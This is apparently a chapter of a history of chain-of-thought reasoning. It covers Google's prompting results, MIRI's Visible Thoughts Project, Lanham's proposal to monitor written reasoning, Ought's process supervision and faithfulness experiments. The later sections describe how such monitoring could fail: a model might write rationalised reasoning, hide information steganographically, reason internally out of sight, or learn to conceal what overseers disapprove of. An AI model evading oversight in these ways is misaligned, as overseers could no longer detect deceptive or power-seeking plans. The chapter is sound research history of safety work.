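In January 2022, two months after the scratchpad paper, another Google team got large models to reason in everyday language by changing only the prompt. They called the method chain-of-thought prompting and tested it on a wide range of problems. Jason Wei was the first author of their paper, and Denny Zhou, who had founded the reasoning team at Google Brain, was the last.

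### Eight worked examples

The examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt are questions with bare answers. Wei and colleagues put a short solution before each answer. One of their examples, slightly shortened, shows the difference:

| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? | The same |
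| Example answer | The answer is 11. | Roger had 5 balls. 2 cans of 3 is 6 balls. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples. It used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many does it have? | The same |
| Model's reply | The answer is 27. | The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, so 23 - 20 = 3. It bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

The researchers wrote eight examples like this by hand and used the same eight for every set of maths problems except the one multiple-choice set. They didn't train the models or tune the examples' wording. The models always output the most likely next token, so nobody could pick the best of several replies, as AI Dungeon players had done.

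The best-known result is for GSM8K, OpenAI's set of school maths problems. Google's largest model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, solved 18% with standard prompts and 57% when the prompt contained eight examples with chains of thought. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on thousands of written solutions and paired with a verifier to choose among its answers. Without the verifier, the fine-tuned model solved 33%.

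The two systems differed in other ways, though. PaLM was about three times the size of GPT-3, and OpenAI's system had a calculator. For a fairer comparison, Wei and Zhou gave PaLM a calculator too, and reported 58% in their public announcement, *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (2022).

The first version of Wei and colleagues' paper did not include PaLM. Its main experiments used LaMDA, an earlier Google model with up to 137 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting raised LaMDA's score on GSM8K from 6.3% to 14.8%.

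The method helped most on problems with several steps. PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without it, according to an appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper. On MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step problems, PaLM's score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. Results on common-sense questions were mixed. PaLM improved from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, while an unaided sports enthusiast scored 84%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two points, and GPT-3's score fell from 79.5% to 73.5%.

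### How large a model had to be

Small models usually did worse with chains of thought. Wei and colleagues found that they wrote fluent but illogical steps, and sometimes repeated themselves without ever reaching an answer. The GSM8K scores show the pattern:

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
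| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning an "emergent" ability because nobody could have predicted the gains in large models by extrapolating from small ones. They put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, but their table suggests it is lower, since chain-of-thought prompting tripled the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score.

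Factors other than size also mattered. The GPT-3 in the table is text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues had tested the original GPT-3 and found its results comparable to those of the largest LaMDA. The two versions of GPT-3 are presumably the same size, so most of the difference in their results probably came from training. Wei and colleagues also warned that a model's size tends to go together with other factors, such as the computing power used to train it.

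The wording of the examples mattered too, though less than the presence of steps. Two other members of the team wrote their own chains for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%. With solutions written by GSM8K's contractors, it scored about 12.6%. On a task where the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after some people had flipped it, scores ranged from 71.4% to 99.6%, depending on who wrote the chains. Two team members couldn't write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one with which the model did the task perfectly.

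### What the ablations rule out

Chain-of-thought prompts change several things at once. The model writes an equation, produces more tokens and mentions relevant facts, and any of these might explain the gain. Wei and colleagues tested each possibility with a different kind of example in the prompt. These are the results for the largest LaMDA on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier problems:

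| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 43.6% |

In the equation test, writing the equation alone gave no benefit on GSM8K, which rules out the idea that the words there add nothing to the formula. The researchers attributed this result to the difficulty of turning a wordy question into a formula in one step. On MAWPS, the equation alone gave about half the benefit of a full chain of thought, so an equation can be enough when it is easy to read off from the question.

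Their example of this is a little unfortunate. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, confusing minutes with points, and then miscalculated the result as 6. The formula equals 9, which happens to be the right answer.

The row of dots tested whether the model only needs more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answers. The row had one dot for each character in the equation, and it didn't help. This fits the theory that steps work by carrying results forward, because a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out. The result doesn't rule out every benefit from empty tokens, because a full chain of thought is usually longer than its equation and nobody had trained the model to use dots. In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues concluded that writing steps in natural language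 was useful "at least in this particular setup", but they later dropped the qualification.

When the model gave its answer first and its steps afterwards, it did no better than with a standard prompt. The steps have to come before the answer, where the model can use them, so the examples must do more than remind the model of relevant knowledge.

None of these tests compares readable steps with equally informative steps that people can't read. Dots carry no information, and a bare equation leaves out much of the reasoning. The experiments therefore show that the content and position of the steps matter, but not that the steps must be in plain English.

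### A window for debugging

Wei and colleagues list four attractive properties of chain of thought. It lets a model use more computation on problems with more steps, it could apply to any task that people can solve in language, and it is easy to get from an existing model. It also provides "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", which suggests how the model might have reached an answer and helps people find where the reasoning went wrong. Wei and colleagues add that fully describing the computation behind an answer remains an open question.

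The remark was already in the January 2022 version, so it wasn't a response to later enthusiasm for monitoring. But they give its purpose as debugging. They used the chains this way, reading 45 mistakes by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to see what a larger model might fix. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and it is obvious from the text that the model went wrong by multiplying 4 by 6 to get 24 pieces. The largest PaLM first converted the wire's length to 48 inches and got 8.

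Elsewhere they gave readability little weight. In an appendix added to a later version, they contrasted their work with research that has models explain their answers, often to make the models more interpretable. They wrote that chain-of-thought prompting aims to break a problem into steps, and that "interpretability is just a side effect". In a conference checklist, they said they expected no direct harm to society from the work, though they noted that the chains are not always factual. Wei and Zhou's announcement presents the method only as a way to improve performance and doesn't mention interpretability.

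The researchers had noticed that the model's steps could be read, which is the property safety researchers wanted, but they valued it as an aid to finding mistakes. They didn't propose using it to detect bad intentions, so theirs wasn't a safety motive in the sense that matters for the history of monitoring. They would have had the same reason to publish the method if nobody could have read the steps.

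No experiment in the paper tests how accurately the written steps reflect the model's reasoning. The closest is the experiment that placed the steps after the answer. It shows that writing the steps first improves accuracy on average, but not whether a particular chain reflects how the model reached a particular answer.

Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains from LaMDA that led to correct answers on GSM8K. They found faulty reasoning in only one or two; the main text and the appendix give different numbers. Of 50 chains that led to wrong answers, 46% needed only a small repair, such as a corrected sum or one more step. By reading the chains, the researchers could check whether the written reasoning was sound, but not whether the model used it to reach its answer. They also warned that right answers from wrong reasoning were much more common when the model had only a few options to choose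 from.

A direct test would change something that affects the answer and check whether the steps reflect it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a test of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. The researchers estimated how much each written step changed the model's expected result. On ordinary questions, at least one step usually made a lasting difference. When the prompt contained a cue, most chains had no such step, and even the steps that mentioned the cue made no lasting difference. The result comes from one small model of a later generation, so it doesn't establish how PaLM's chains worked. But it shows that reading a chain isn't enough to validate it, because text can look like reasoning and still have little effect on the outcome.

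### Five words instead of eight examples

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google found that a model didn't need the worked examples (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning.

Their method uses two prompts. One example question is how many punches Joe throws in a fight of five three-minute rounds if he throws 25 punches a minute.

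1. The first prompt contains the question and "Let's think step by step". The model writes that Joe throws 25 punches in one minute, 75 in three minutes and 375 in five rounds.
2. The second prompt contains all of that text, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes it with 375.

The researchers added the second prompt because they needed a number that a program could grade, and without examples to copy, the model had no set format for its answer.

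They ran most of their tests on text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with chains of thought | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The phrase therefore did much better than eight ordinary examples, though not as well as eight with written steps. It also didn't require examples suited to the task. When Kojima and colleagues used chains of thought from common-sense questions as examples for MultiArith, the model scored only 27.0%. On GSM8K, the phrase raised PaLM's score from 12.5% to 43.0%.

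The phrase led to its own kinds of mistakes. Sometimes the model only restated the question, and sometimes it reached the right answer but then kept going and changed it to a wrong one.

Some of the other gains they report depend on how they collected the answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model appears to improve from 12.7% to 54.8%. But guessing would score about half, so the 12.7% probably reflects a problem with the answer format. When the researchers ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without "Let's think step by step" and 52.3% with it, so the steps gave no benefit. The same change made little difference on MultiArith and GSM8K, so those gains are much more secure.

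Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. These are some of the results:

| Added text | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| (nothing added) | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

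Reynolds and McDonell had proposed the third phrase in 2021 without measuring it. Kojima and colleagues credit them and show that it worked nearly as well as "Let's think step by step". The top two phrases differ by about eight questions out of 600, so there is no good reason to think that "step by step" is the best possible wording. "First," isn't an instruction, so it probably works as the GPT-3 players' characters did, by making a worked solution the natural way to continue.

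### What the authors were after

In the first version of their paper, Wei and colleagues wrote that larger models did better at most language tasks, but not at those that need slow, deliberate reasoning. They wanted to find out whether chains of thought would let larger models improve at these tasks too. This is the best evidence of their motive because they wrote it at the time.

Zhou has since given several talks about the work. In the slides for one, *LLM Reasoning* (2024), he says that he wanted AI to learn from only a few examples, as people do, and that machine learning lacked the reasoning that makes this possible. He illustrates this with a task he invented, in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Elon Musk" becomes "nk". Ordinary machine learning would need many labelled examples to learn this trivial rule, while a language model needed only one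 example with the reasoning written out.

In *Large Language Model Reasoning*, a Stanford lecture that survives as a machine transcript, Zhou recalls how he came up with the last-letter task. He first tried joining first letters, but models could already do that because the web is full of initials. When he switched to last letters, every model failed. He also recalls that in the summer of 2021 his group found that training on human-written solutions didn't generalise well to reasoning, and that adding more data didn't fix it.

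Zhou gave the lecture on 29 April 2025, according to his slides (Zhou, 2025, *LLM Reasoning*), more than three years after the paper appeared. The January 2022 paper supports part of his story, since it includes the last-letter task and says that models could already join first letters. His memory is the only source for the failed training in 2021 and the order in which he had his ideas.

Zhou recalled thinking that the Tokyo paper's phrase "Let's think step by step" was a joke until he tried it on PaLM. He knew how Google had built PaLM and was sure that nobody had prepared it for the phrase, so he was shocked when it worked. Kojima and colleagues thank Wei and Zhou for helping them run the PaLM experiments, which fits his account, although only he can vouch for his reaction.

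Zhou did sometimes advertise readability. In the seminar abstract *Teach Language Models to Reason*, Zhou (2023) says that the methods beat earlier records with 1% or even 0.1% of the labelled examples "while being fully interpretable". This is a stronger claim than he and his co-authors made in the paper, where they left open how well a chain describes the computation. He mentions interpretability as an added benefit in a passage about accuracy and data, and doesn't connect it with controlling AI systems.

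Kojima and colleagues hoped to encourage researchers to look for broad abilities "hidden inside" language models before building training sets. They come closest to a safety concern when they suggest that prompting without examples could let researchers study a model's biases with less distortion. A University of Tokyo centre for Saudi-Japanese cooperation funded the work, and they name no AI safety funder. Wei's team worked at Google and ran its experiments on Google's hardware and OpenAI's public service.

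Nothing in the papers or the later talks suggests that safety researchers supplied the idea or the money for either project. The test scores were reason enough for the authors to pursue the work. Somebody may have influenced them without leaving a trace, but their account has no gap that such an influence would help to explain.

The discovery did give safety researchers a different reason for concern. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak calls it a case study in AI risk because, by his account, nobody discovered how much more GPT-3 could do until 19 months after its paper came out. He takes this as a sign that developers may be unable to measure a model's abilities reliably before they release it. The delay was shorter than he suggests, since players had found the trick within weeks of getting access. But his point holds, because OpenAI had still released the model before people knew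 about the ability. Wei and colleagues similarly concluded, without mentioning risk, that scores from standard prompts give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

### From a prompt to a default

The next improvement was self-consistency, in which Xuezhi Wang, Wei, Zhou and others had the model write many solutions to the same problem and took the most common final answer. In an example from Zhou's 2024 slides, about a woman who sells the eggs she has left each day, two solutions reach $18 by different routes and one reaches $26, so the method picks $18. Self-consistency raised PaLM to 74% on GSM8K. It counts only the final answers, without checking the reasoning behind them, so its success didn't depend on anyone reading the steps.

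Wang and Zhou later found that models can reason step by step without being prompted to. Zhou gives the example of someone who has three apples and whose father has two more than that. When asked how many they have together, a model may be most likely to reply "5 apples". If it starts with its second most likely first word instead, it may work out that the father has five and the total is eight. This example is an illustration rather than a measured result, but Wang and Zhou did find step-by-step solutions among models' less likely replies. They also found that models tended to be more confident of the final answer when they had written the steps. On this view, a chain-of-thought prompt makes a step-by-step solution the model's most likely reply.

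That helps explain why developers could replace the prompt with training. Zhou found both kinds of prompt unsatisfactory. He said that if he already knew how to solve a similar problem, he wouldn't need to ask, and that it would be odd to have to tell a person to think step by step before they would think. Training models on solutions they had written themselves, which was central to later reasoning models, made such prompts unnecessary. Wei took part in both stages, going on to work on OpenAI's o1. On his website, he describes his Google work as having "popularized" chain-of-thought prompting, a more modest claim than having invented it.

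Wei and colleagues expected the method to help most when a problem was hard and took several steps, the model was large, and increasing model size alone had brought little improvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the necessary size is falling as developers train models specifically to write chains of thought. It also confirms that "Let's think step by step" often helps less than examples written for the task.

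Reasoning models write out steps without being asked, and telling them to do so can worsen their performance. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites results on tasks from cognitive psychology in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. The scores of non-reasoning models also fell, but by less.

Prompts can still affect how long a model thinks. The guide describes asking ChatGPT to count the references in a document. ChatGPT gave the wrong number after thinking for under five seconds in one conversation, and the right number after about 400 seconds in another. The guide therefore recommends telling models to "think hard", though a single example doesn't show how much this helps.

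*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tests a prompt that makes a reasoning model skip its thinking and go straight to its final solution. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was right. As *k* grew, models that skipped the thinking did as well as those that didn't, or better, while using far fewer tokens. This doesn't show that a single quick attempt is as good as a long one, and the solution itself can still contain steps.

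## MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project, 2021–2024

On 29 November 2021, two months before Google's chain-of-thought paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, offered $1.2 million for a dataset that would teach language models to write down their thoughts while telling a story. MIRI wanted the readable text itself, whereas Google's researchers wanted more right answers and treated readable steps as a side effect. In the announcement, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, hypothesized that training a model to produce "visible thoughts" would make it easier to understand, and perhaps also more capable, "though this is not the goal".

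### Stories with the thinking left in

MIRI chose text adventures in the style of AI Dungeon and called the narrator the "dungeon master". Soares reasoned that English prose was among the things AI systems produced best, and that an unusually introspective author could write down why they continued a story as they did. MIRI therefore asked authors to write both the story and the dungeon master's thoughts, which would be visible to the people operating the system but not to players.

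A complete story, called a run, would have about 1,000 steps. This is one step, paraphrased from the example in the announcement. The player's character is a new student at a magical academy and has just heard a shout.

| Part of the step | Content |
|---|---|
| Thoughts before the prompt | Morven, an aggressive fire mage, shouted on finding a zombie, and will attack it with fire. The player's roommate, Lior, recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry that Morven is about to set something alight. |
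| Prompt, shown to the player | Lior says it sounded like Morven and hopes the academy isn't about to burn. |
| Thoughts after the prompt | None |
| Player's action | Asks whether to go and look, or whether that is too dangerous. |
| Thoughts after the action | The player's character is talking to Lior. |
| Outcome | The dungeon master repeats the question as part of the story, addressed to Lior. |

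The player learns only that Lior is worried about a fire. Anyone who reads the thoughts also knows about the zombie and can make a good guess at what happens next.

Authors had to mark different kinds of thoughts. MIRI's page for writers used two terms borrowed from Sherlock Holmes. "Watsonian" thoughts are about events inside the fictional world, such as what Lior knows. "Doylist" thoughts are about the story as a story, such as a note that the shout is meant to introduce the zombies. Authors also marked facts to remember, so that the story wouldn't contradict them later. They could include moments when the dungeon master noticed that the plot had stalled and rethought it.

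An average step would be about 300 words long, including about 250 words of thoughts. A run would be about 300,000 words, which MIRI estimated would take a skilled author two months to write. MIRI guessed that training would need about 100 runs, or 30 million words.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs, or about $20 a step, and $1 million in total for a further hundred, or about $10 a step. The $1 million was partly a budget, as MIRI hoped that someone would build an organisation to produce the runs, pay the writers and keep whatever was left.

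### One model, two modes

Once it had the data, MIRI planned to retrain a large language model such as GPT-3 to work in two modes. In the first mode, the model would read the recent part of the story, including earlier thoughts, and predict the next thought. In the second, it would read the same history plus the new thought and write the prompt. If *h* is the history, *t* the author's next thought and *x* the author's next prompt, the training would minimise two quantities:

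$$-\log p(t \mid h) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log p(x \mid h, t)$$

Each loss is zero if the model gives the author's actual words a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. The model would learn to imitate an author's thoughts, and then to continue the story as an author with those thoughts would.

Soares intended the thoughts to help produce the story, rather than explain one the model had already written. He proposed to check this by changing the thoughts. If an operator replaced the zombie with a burnt breakfast, for example, the story should change to match. He also wanted to see whether an untrained observer could use the thoughts to predict where the story was going.

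Training a model in two modes wouldn't guarantee that it passed. In the second mode, the model could learn to ignore the thought whenever the history alone was enough to predict the prompt. Even if it used the thought, it could make other decisions internally that never appeared in the text. In the first mode, it would learn what a human author might think at that point in the story, which could be quite different from how the model chose its words.

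Soares accepted part of this. He described the plan as less ambitious than Circuits, a line of research led by Chris Olah that directly examines the inner workings of neural networks, because the plan did not explain how the model arrived at its thoughts.

The length of the runs was a more practical problem, because GPT-3 could read only about 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly five steps of a 1,000-step story. Some readers of the announcement argued that many short runs would give more varied data and be easier to collect. MIRI replied that long stories were easier to write per step, but that it would gladly pay for shorter ones if they were complete and coherent.

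Another reader suggested trying the idea on mathematics first, because a computer program can write out the steps of a calculation automatically. Google's scratchpad researchers could generate steps this way for addition problems and Python programs, but MIRI had to pay people to write each thought in its dataset.

### Soares's doubts

Soares wrote that many proposals for aligning AI, including some by Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, relied on AI systems having thoughts that people can interpret. For instance, a plan to catch deception early may assume that people can inspect what the AI is thinking. He had little hope for such plans, "for a variety of reasons" that he didn't list. But he and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky still wanted evidence of whether modern AI systems could do their thinking through readable text.

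He also warned that the people behind those proposals might not accept the experiment as a test of their ideas, and that GPT-3 might be unable to use the data. In that case, he hoped a later model could.

MIRI wanted the project to produce recruits as well as a dataset. Soares thought MIRI's main constraint was a shortage of people who could run projects without constant supervision, and he hoped to find some through the prize. Anyone who did well could expect a job offer.

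### The capability warning

In the announcement's "Notes on Closure" section, Soares discussed whether MIRI should have kept the work private. He found it plausible that training on the runs would make models more capable. He expected their stories to have more coherent plots, better-sustained tension and fewer contradictions. The method might also work beyond stories, and he pointed out that it would have to in order to help align a very advanced AI.

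That condition creates a difficulty for anyone who wants readable reasoning for safety. A method that works only for storytelling is of little use for controlling an AI that does research or writes software, but one that works for those tasks may also make the AI better at them. MIRI therefore had to risk a larger capability gain to pursue the larger safety benefit.

MIRI's policy was to pursue projects that could plausibly affect capability only if the benefit to alignment outweighed the likely boost to capability, and to start them privately. It tried this project privately in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. Soares said MIRI also went public because other people were publishing related work and he expected the capability gains to be relatively modest. One of the publications he linked to had a co-author from EleutherAI, which by Gwern's account had rediscovered the GPT-3 players'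 trick.

Soares was right that others were close, since Google's scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers both came out within about two months. He was estimating the effect of one dataset of fantasy stories, and "modest" may have been accurate for that. It would have been wrong for written reasoning in general, as PaLM's results soon showed. He saw that written thoughts could make models more capable, but gave no sign of expecting the gains in mathematics and programming that made reasoning models valuable.

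### What the writers delivered

By 19 January 2022, MIRI had a successful partial run of 266 steps, about a quarter of the planned length. It earned its authors $5,320, at $20 a step. MIRI recommended it in its newsletter as a model for other runs.

MIRI kept the project going for two more years. In a tax filing quoted by Intellispect, a website that collects data on non-profits, MIRI reported expanding the project in 2022. MIRI also recruited beyond its own circle. *Open Thread 262* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people interested in AI risk, advertised $100 for good first attempts.

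According to the page for writers, an applicant received $100 for six to eight steps and an outline of the story, then $50 for five more steps if the reviewers liked the first batch. Successful applicants got a contract at $10 a step, or about 3 cents a word.

In March 2023, MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes for new runs, and that October it stopped recruiting writers. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, apparently based on MIRI's filing for 2023, still lists the project among MIRI's research activities.

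MIRI announced in its *May 2024 Newsletter* that it was closing the project. It had hoped to get a useful dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but wrote that "neither hope played out". Machine learning had also advanced in the meantime, and data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. MIRI thanked the "many writers" who had contributed, but didn't say how many runs were finished or mention a trained model.

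The cost is also unclear, because MIRI's accounts have no separate line for the project. Writers' pay probably falls under contract services, which also covers other contractors. Contract services for the whole organisation came to $734,266 in 2022, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024), and the research share in 2023 was $932,271. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025) put the research share for 2024 at $481,920. These figures give at most a rough ceiling on what the writers earned, and they don't show that MIRI spent close to the $1.2 million it had offered. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describes its 2024 research as work on AI governance and doesn't mention the project.

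There is no public sign that anyone trained a model on the runs, although a member of EleutherAI had offered to do it for free. MIRI lacked enough data, and the offer makes it unlikely that a shortage of engineers or computing power stopped the experiment. No later work on reasoning models is known to cite the project, though researchers can pick up an idea from a forum post without citing it.

### An early idea with little effect

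The project is good evidence that safety researchers could become interested in written reasoning for their own reasons. MIRI's private attempt in mid-2021 came before both Google papers, and Soares explained the idea by pointing to alignment proposals rather than test scores. MIRI wanted to train the model, which is closer than prompting to how companies build reasoning models. It also warned about the effect on capability before the Google papers appeared.

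Some of this rests on MIRI's word, since the announcement is the only source for the private attempt. Ling and colleagues and the GPT-3 players had the idea before MIRI did. MIRI took its format from AI Dungeon, so its staff may have known about the players' trick, although Soares doesn't mention it. MIRI probably came up with the idea independently of Google, but not necessarily of the players.

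There is a stronger case that the project had no effect on later research. MIRI announced it too late to prompt Google's scratchpad experiments. Wei and colleagues then needed only eight short examples, while MIRI was still looking for people to write 30 million words. Both papers would almost certainly have appeared when they did even if MIRI had never announced the project.

Even a complete dataset might have contributed little to later reasoning models. Developers can automatically reward a model for answering a maths problem correctly, but they can't automatically check whether a story has developed correctly. The runs would have given models examples of human thinking to imitate, but no comparable way to improve on them.

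The project may still have influenced other safety researchers, who could read and discuss the announcement on LessWrong. Any such influence would more likely appear in later proposals for overseeing written reasoning than in the models themselves.

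## Externalized reasoning oversight and the case for advancing readable systems, 2022–2023

By the summer of 2022, a short prompt could make a large model write out its reasoning steps, so alignment researchers could study written reasoning without paying authors for it, although MIRI was still doing so. On 3 August, Tamera Lanham proposed externalized reasoning oversight on LessWrong. Under her plan, developers would make a model reason in text and check the text for signs that it was planning something people wouldn't approve of.

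Lanham had a background in machine learning and was taking part in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. Her plan brought the technique from capability research into safety research, and she didn't claim to have invented it. She cited chain-of-thought prompting and scratchpads, and noted that methods of this kind had recently set a record of 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. She later said it was an advantage that her plan built on something developers already did to improve performance. She thanked Kyle McDonell, who had co-written the 2021 advice to delay the verdict, and Leo Gao of EleutherAI, so she had talked to people who knew the early GPT-3 experiments.

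### Three conditions

AIs with many different goals would benefit from deceiving people or gaining power, so a misaligned model might reason its way to either. Lanham named three conditions for catching such reasoning in the text a model writes.

First, researchers need tests of whether the reasoning is "authentic", a word Lanham admitted she had defined only vaguely. The written steps should produce the answer, and they shouldn't leave out anything a monitor would object to. Researchers can edit a step in the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. She put her draft tests behind a simple puzzle to keep web crawlers from adding them to a future model's training data.

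Second, developers need models that pass the tests and perform about as well as ordinary ones, or they won't be a realistic alternative. Lanham suggested building models with fewer layers, which can do less reasoning internally and have to rely more on the text. She also suggested using a second network to predict the answer from the model's internal state partway through the chain, and training the model to make those predictions fail. This would discourage the model from settling on an answer early. A later post, *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, pursues a similar aim and notes that researchers have put comparatively little effort into keeping reasoning in text.

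Third, the reasoning has to be checked. Lanham proposed automated tools, possibly simpler than the model itself, that would block an action and raise an alarm if they found deception or power-seeking. Developers could also train the model on people's approval of its reasoning. She warned that this might only teach the model to hide what people disapproved of.

### How the plan could fail

The reasoning a model writes out might not be the reasoning behind its answer. One reader pointed out that people often decide for one reason and then talk themselves into a more respectable one, even in private, and asked what would stop a language model from doing the same. Lanham hoped tests would detect steps that made no difference to the answer.

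The text might also read normally to a person while its phrasing passes hidden information to the model's later steps, which is called steganography. Another reader explained how this could happen without any intent to deceive. If developers reward right answers, they also reward any wording that helps the model reach them, including wording that packs more information into each token than human writing does. Penalising text that differs from human writing would preserve only the appearance of human reasoning.

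Finally, training might lead models to reason internally, where nobody can read it. The same reader described a "legibility penalty", because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. A developer who insists on explanations could lose to one who doesn't. Someone else agreed that this had been the trend in AI, but hoped that mathematics and programming, where it is easier to give explanations, would be enough to make AI very valuable. In a later interview, Lanham said she had become more worried that ordinary progress would produce another way to give models extra computation without a readable trace.

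John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the plan could fail even if the reasoning was authentic. An AI might harm people as a side effect of a large project without thinking about them, so its chain of thought would contain nothing suspicious. The monitor would have to predict the consequences itself. Lanham replied that other models could look for side effects, but that her plan was aimed specifically at models that reason in ways people would reject.

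### Ought's alternative

The next day, a member of Ought replied that the lab's work was a similar bet. Ought was a ten-person AI lab that took what it called a product-driven approach to alignment. Its product was Elicit, a research assistant that helped people review scientific literature.

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from April 2022, explains the thinking behind Elicit. Most machine learning systems learn from how good their results are. Ought wanted people to judge whether each step was the right thing to do. For example, someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them could:

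1. Say what kind of supplement and benefit they mean.
2. Search for relevant studies.
3. Check whether each study covers similar people, has a control group and is free of serious flaws.
4. Discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest.

A person can check each of these steps, even if it would take years to learn whether the advice was good. Ought used the term "factored cognition" for splitting a task into small parts that make sense on their own.

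It argued that working this way would improve both capability and safety. Developers can easily get data on whether a video keeps people watching, but not on whether a policy will work out over thirty years. If AI learned only from results, it would therefore improve faster at persuasion than at the long-range planning people need to manage AI. A powerful system that learns from measured results might also tamper with the measurements, while a system made of steps that people understand would give them "safety by construction".

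Ought therefore openly wanted to make AI more capable at certain tasks for the sake of safety, and argued that the two aims would eventually converge. But Ought (2022) acknowledged that the history of machine learning was one of "outcomes winning". Developers can almost always raise a score by training all the parts of a system together, but the parts then stop doing the separate jobs people designed them for. Ought hoped process-based systems could be built to reject such changes. One reader asked why a company would build a system to reject changes that would improve its results.

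In its reply to Lanham, Ought said that her plan allowed training the whole chain on its final answer, which Ought avoided. Ought's method gave each step to a separate run of the model that couldn't see the rest of the work. To find out whether a medical trial used a placebo, and which one, the system would run several such steps, and staff could inspect each step's input and output. Later steps have only the earlier steps' output to work from, which makes reasoning for show harder. Hidden reasoning is still possible within a single step, so the steps have to be small.

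Ought said its essay contained "almost no new ideas" and gave most of the credit to Christiano and to Jon Uesato, who later worked on step-by-step feedback at DeepMind. Unlike the systems Ought proposed, reasoning models write one long chain in which each step has access to all the earlier ones. Developers train them largely on whether the final answer is right, the kind of training Ought had warned about.

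### Four ways to tamper with a chain

Lanham joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and tested her first condition in experiments. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites her 2022 work. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter model trained as a chat assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each, then altered the chains in four ways and checked the model's answers.

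| Change to the chain | Suspicion it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after a given sentence | The model had already settled on its answer | Depended heavily on the task |
| Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue | The model ignores what it has written | Depended heavily on the task |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The wording carries hidden information | Accuracy stayed about the same |
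| Replace the whole chain with dots | The model only needs more computation | No gain in accuracy |

In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%. Continuing from the altered reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. They describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer. The model followed the altered reasoning even though the correct figure of 24% was still in the question.

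To compare tasks, they calculated a score for how much the answer depended on the chain. Let *s(x)* be the proportion of answers that stay the same when the model sees only a fraction *x* of its reasoning. The score is the area above that curve:

$$\int_0^1 \big(1-s(x)\big)\,dx$$

They averaged this over chains of different lengths. A score of 0 means that cutting the chain never changed the answer. For inserted mistakes, *x* is the point where the mistake appears.

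| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Score, cut chains | Score, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
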